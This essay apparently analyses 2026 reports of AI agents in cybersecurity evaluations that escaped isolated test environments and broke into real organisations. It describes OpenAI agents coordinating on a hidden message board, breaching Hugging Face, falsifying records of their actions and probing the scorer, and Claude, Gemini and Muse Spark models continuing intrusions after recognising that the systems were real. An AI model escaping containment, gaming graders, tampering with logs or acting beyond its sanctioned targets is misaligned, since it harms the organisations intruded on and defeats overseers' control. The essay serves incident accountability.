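| Questions | What happened, why the safeguards did not stop it, how training contributed, and what to change | Seven agreed questions on the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the test itself |
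| Outside the scope | A continuing review of how OpenAI handles such incidents | The safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's response and remedies |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, then invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set after they pointed out gaps. They tested the larger set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A check like this is much better evidence of completeness than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

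The investigators could not query the research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the incident.

Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about how depending on OpenAI for access affected their report. They wrote that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Ceasefire monitors in Ukraine also worried about losing access, but Wijk and colleagues told readers about their concern in the report itself.

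### From shared facts to motive, cause and fault

Both reports describe agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The research model did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

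Both also connect the behaviour to test tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had answered 198 of the 898 tasks correctly. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. This is higher than OpenAI's 22 per cent, probably because a model can sometimes get a correct answer in a way the creators did not intend.

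The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate a passing answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. Stealing solutions would not have helped the agents much if they could already generate passing answers, so the investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events better.

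The evidence for either motive is mostly text the agents wrote while working through their tasks. The investigators had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in that time, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their claims about the attacking agents' reasoning therefore deserve more caution than their message counts.

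Published accounts of the motive also changed. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach noted that a later edit to one account replaced firm language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. He reasonably argued that a correction is not a failure if it is dated and disclosed.

The reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all of them small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but a reader cannot tell whether they do. OpenAI read and commented on the investigators' draft, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. If each side had been able to reply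 to the other, a sentence identifying the logs might have settled the question.

OpenAI is the only source for the deeper causes. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that an independent investigation should ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The agreed scope excluded both questions. OpenAI answered them itself, and made the unflattering finding that training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they had no reason to touch. It also claimed that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That claim may be correct, but it reassures OpenAI's customers and comes from preliminary experiments that no outsider had a mandate to check.

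OpenAI's report also contains much of the evidence needed to judge fault. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to agents using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and they took it offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet.

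OpenAI said that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI's wording is close to a causal statement, while Axios' word "failed" assigns fault. The best support for that claim of fault would be a written rule that required staff to stop a test after such an alert.

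Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, published her own judgement of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence instead of in the joint report. She called the incident a major warning shot and stated that the opinions were hers alone. Publishing opinions separately is a simple way for an investigator to speak freely without asking readers of the report to accept them along with its facts.

### Irregular and its customers

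The next cases involved Irregular, a contractor that tests the hacking abilities of new models for several large AI developers and has offices in Israel and the United States. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google later confirmed another case.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first to disclose. After OpenAI's announcement in July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, one for each organisation that a model had attacked:

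- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Its reasoning had considered that this might be the real internet, then rejected the idea.
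- An unreleased research model entered one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and, elsewhere in the same post, to a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding involves two parties, while a misconfiguration suggests a mistake by whoever set up the machines. Anthropic named precautions that both companies could have taken, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which committed it to repairs without conceding fault.

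OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had notified it of a similar case six days earlier. A fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, so the model attacked the real website. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. It also confirmed that the model had exploited a weakness at a company, which Meta did not name. According to EDRM (2026), Meta had not confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's internal systems. A careful record would list the alteration as a claim and cite its source.

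Google's case came out last. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, and Google confirmed this in September after The Wall Street Journal reported it. In one break-in, the model guessed a password at a company with the same name as the test's fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two, it used publicly available credentials it had found. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* presents the shared name and the guessed password as separate cases, so it describes four break-ins at three companies.

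### Irregular's account and the number of incidents

In its first public comment, posted on X, Irregular said that these risks would require closer cooperation across the industry, according to PBS. In August, it gave a fuller account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, where it attributed the shared name to "human oversight" and wrote that internet access had been available unintentionally. It also wrote that the models' instructions contained the internal addresses where they should find the target, and that the models attacked the real domain without being instructed to.

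Anthropic wrote that its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. This is compatible with Irregular's statement, since a prompt can tell a model where the target is without forbidding it to look elsewhere. But Irregular's version suggests that the model was disobedient, while Anthropic's suggests that the instructions were incomplete. Irregular added that the real domain lacked several common security practices. This may well be accurate, but it puts some of the blame on a company that had not agreed to take part and had no chance to reply.

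Irregular also said that all the disclosures up to then concerned the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and were "not materially separate incidents". This conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the security researcher Alan Woodward said that a shared root cause does not make several events a single incident. He is right. Safety investigators usually count three aircraft crashes caused by the same faulty part as three accidents.

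Woodward also complained that Irregular had given three incompatible explanations for the shared name: an oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the appearance of new domains after a test has been designed. This criticism is less convincing, because staff can overlook a domain partly because it is obscure, and Irregular mentioned new domains as a general lesson without claiming that this one was new. Still, Irregular could have ended the argument by publishing the dates of its name check and the domain's registration.

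The four developers' first disclosures add up to eight break-ins, and Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). There may be fewer victims than break-ins, since Irregular wrote that models from a few of its customers had been involved with the same domain. Irregular is best placed to publish a total because only it has dealt with all the customers, but The Record noted that it had not done so.

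The OECD's automated monitor also had problems recording these events. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Three weeks later the monitor added a separate entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so Anthropic's cases appear twice. Both summaries present the misconfiguration as an established cause, although the claim came from companies with an interest in that explanation.

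The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, showed that fuller disclosure was possible. It found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own tests that July, in which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute named its own unclear instructions as a potential contributing cause. The Record credited the institute with naming the models, saying how many incidents there were and when they were detected, and promising an independent review.

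### When notice becomes its own dispute

Google said it did not need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat. In each case the model had stopped before doing further damage. Google did tell the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities.

This reasoning is weak because it let Google's own favourable view of the event decide whether the public heard about it. A duty to report any unauthorised access would have avoided the problem. Google's silence also affected Irregular's account, which Irregular said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so readers in August could not know that a fourth developer was involved, although Irregular says it had told all the affected developers in late July.

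Anthropic's dates are easier to assess. It began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. It told the public on 30 July. Few people would object to how quickly Anthropic acted once its review began, but the earliest incident dated from April, so at least one victim may have gone about three months without knowing.

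Similar intervals mattered in the Australian Medicare portal case. The access occurred in June 2026, OpenAI discovered it in August, the government received notice in September, and a hearing followed in October. The timing of the notice became a separate dispute from the one about the access.

Describing both gaps as "delay" obscures the difference between them. The gap between June and August raises questions about monitoring, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, while the one between August and September raises questions about candour. OpenAI may have needed some of that later period to establish what had happened, but a government can't look for damage or warn the people affected until it has been told.

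A record can state as fact when the access happened, when an employee first saw evidence of it, when the company knew whose system it was, and when the notice went out and what it said. Whether the company should have acted sooner would depend on a legal deadline or a promise in a contract.

### A model record of one case

The break-in at the company that shared its name with a fictional target is the best of the cases involving Irregular to use for an example record, because both Anthropic and Irregular have described it. The record below contains no finding of fault.

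| Entry | Statement | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed fact | During security tests in 2026, a model entered the systems of a real organisation and reached a production database. | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Agreed fact | The fictional target in the test shared its name with the organisation's domain. | Both |
| Agreed fact | The test environment had internet access that neither company intended. | Both |
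| One party's claim | The model reached several hundred rows of production data over four runs. | Anthropic |
| Disputed fact: number of incidents | This was one of three incidents, each with its own scenario. | Anthropic |
| | The disclosures share one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. | Irregular |
| Disputed emphasis: instructions | The prompt denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look. | Anthropic |
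| | The instructions gave the target's internal addresses and did not tell the model to attack the real domain. | Irregular |
| Attribution | Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs. Anthropic developed the model and wrote the prompt. Irregular built the environment. | Anthropic for the model and prompt; both for the environment |
| Causal claim, well supported | The break-in would not have happened without internet access. | Follows from both accounts |
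| Causal claim, untested | The model would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. | Anthropic |
| Causal claim, untested | The intrusion would have been smaller if the model had stopped once its reasoning recognised a real system. | Inferred from Anthropic's account |
| Open question | Who had the job of checking the network before the test? | |
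| Open question | When did Irregular check the name, and when did somebody register the domain? | |
| Open question | Did other developers' models enter the same organisation? | |
| Open question | Does the organisation accept this account of what the model took? | |

"Agreed" here means only that Anthropic and Irregular agree. Both have reasons to play the incident down, and neither has named the organisation. The last open question in the table is therefore more important than its position suggests. An editor could send the organisation a draft through Anthropic.

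The record lists the instructions under "disputed emphasis" because the two companies' statements don't contradict each other. If it listed the instructions as a disputed fact, readers would assume that one company was wrong. Publishing the full prompt would probably resolve the matter, and would be more useful than another statement from either company.

### The model, the developer and the contractor

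The deployer field is the hardest to fill in. Anthropic wrote the prompt and was testing its own model. Irregular supplied the environment and says it routinely runs such tests. The AI Incident Database defines "deployer" broadly enough that an editor could list both companies as alleged deployers and Anthropic also as the developer. That entry would be accurate, but it would not show who controlled the network settings.

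The usual labels for the cause also suggest who is to blame, with "misconfiguration" implicating the contractor and "misalignment" (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend) implicating the developer. Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

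The different conclusions are partly justified. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open. But an open connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. The research model stopped in another test, so stopping was at least possible for a Claude model. Anthropic warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

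The connection and the model's conduct can both be causes, and an investigator could measure how much each contributed. The test would have to run in a sealed copy of the environment, with a simulated version of the real company. The investigator could run Opus 4.7 a few hundred times with the original prompt and a few hundred times with a clear list of permitted targets, then repeat both with a newer model. If nearly every run kept to the permitted targets once the prompt listed them, the instructions would be the more important cause. If many runs still went after other targets, the developer would have more to explain about the model's conduct.

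The act is also hard to name. These tests instruct a model to break into something, so the companies had asked for an attack, and only the target was wrong. For the victim, it was an ordinary intrusion. "Unauthorised access" is the best term because it means that the owner did not consent and implies nothing about what the model knew.

Claims about what the model knew should not go beyond the evidence. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems were part of the exercise, but an investigator can verify only that the model's written reasoning described them that way. A record could quote that reasoning and note where in the run it appeared, much as an accident report quotes a cockpit recording. It should also state who holds the transcript and whether the agent could have altered it, since agents in the Hugging Face case tried to alter theirs.

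Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models. The review would give METR better access than it had to the main model in the OpenAI case, and could test several of the causal claims in the model record. It could not establish who should have checked the network, because the evidence for that is in the contract and the emails between Anthropic and Irregular.
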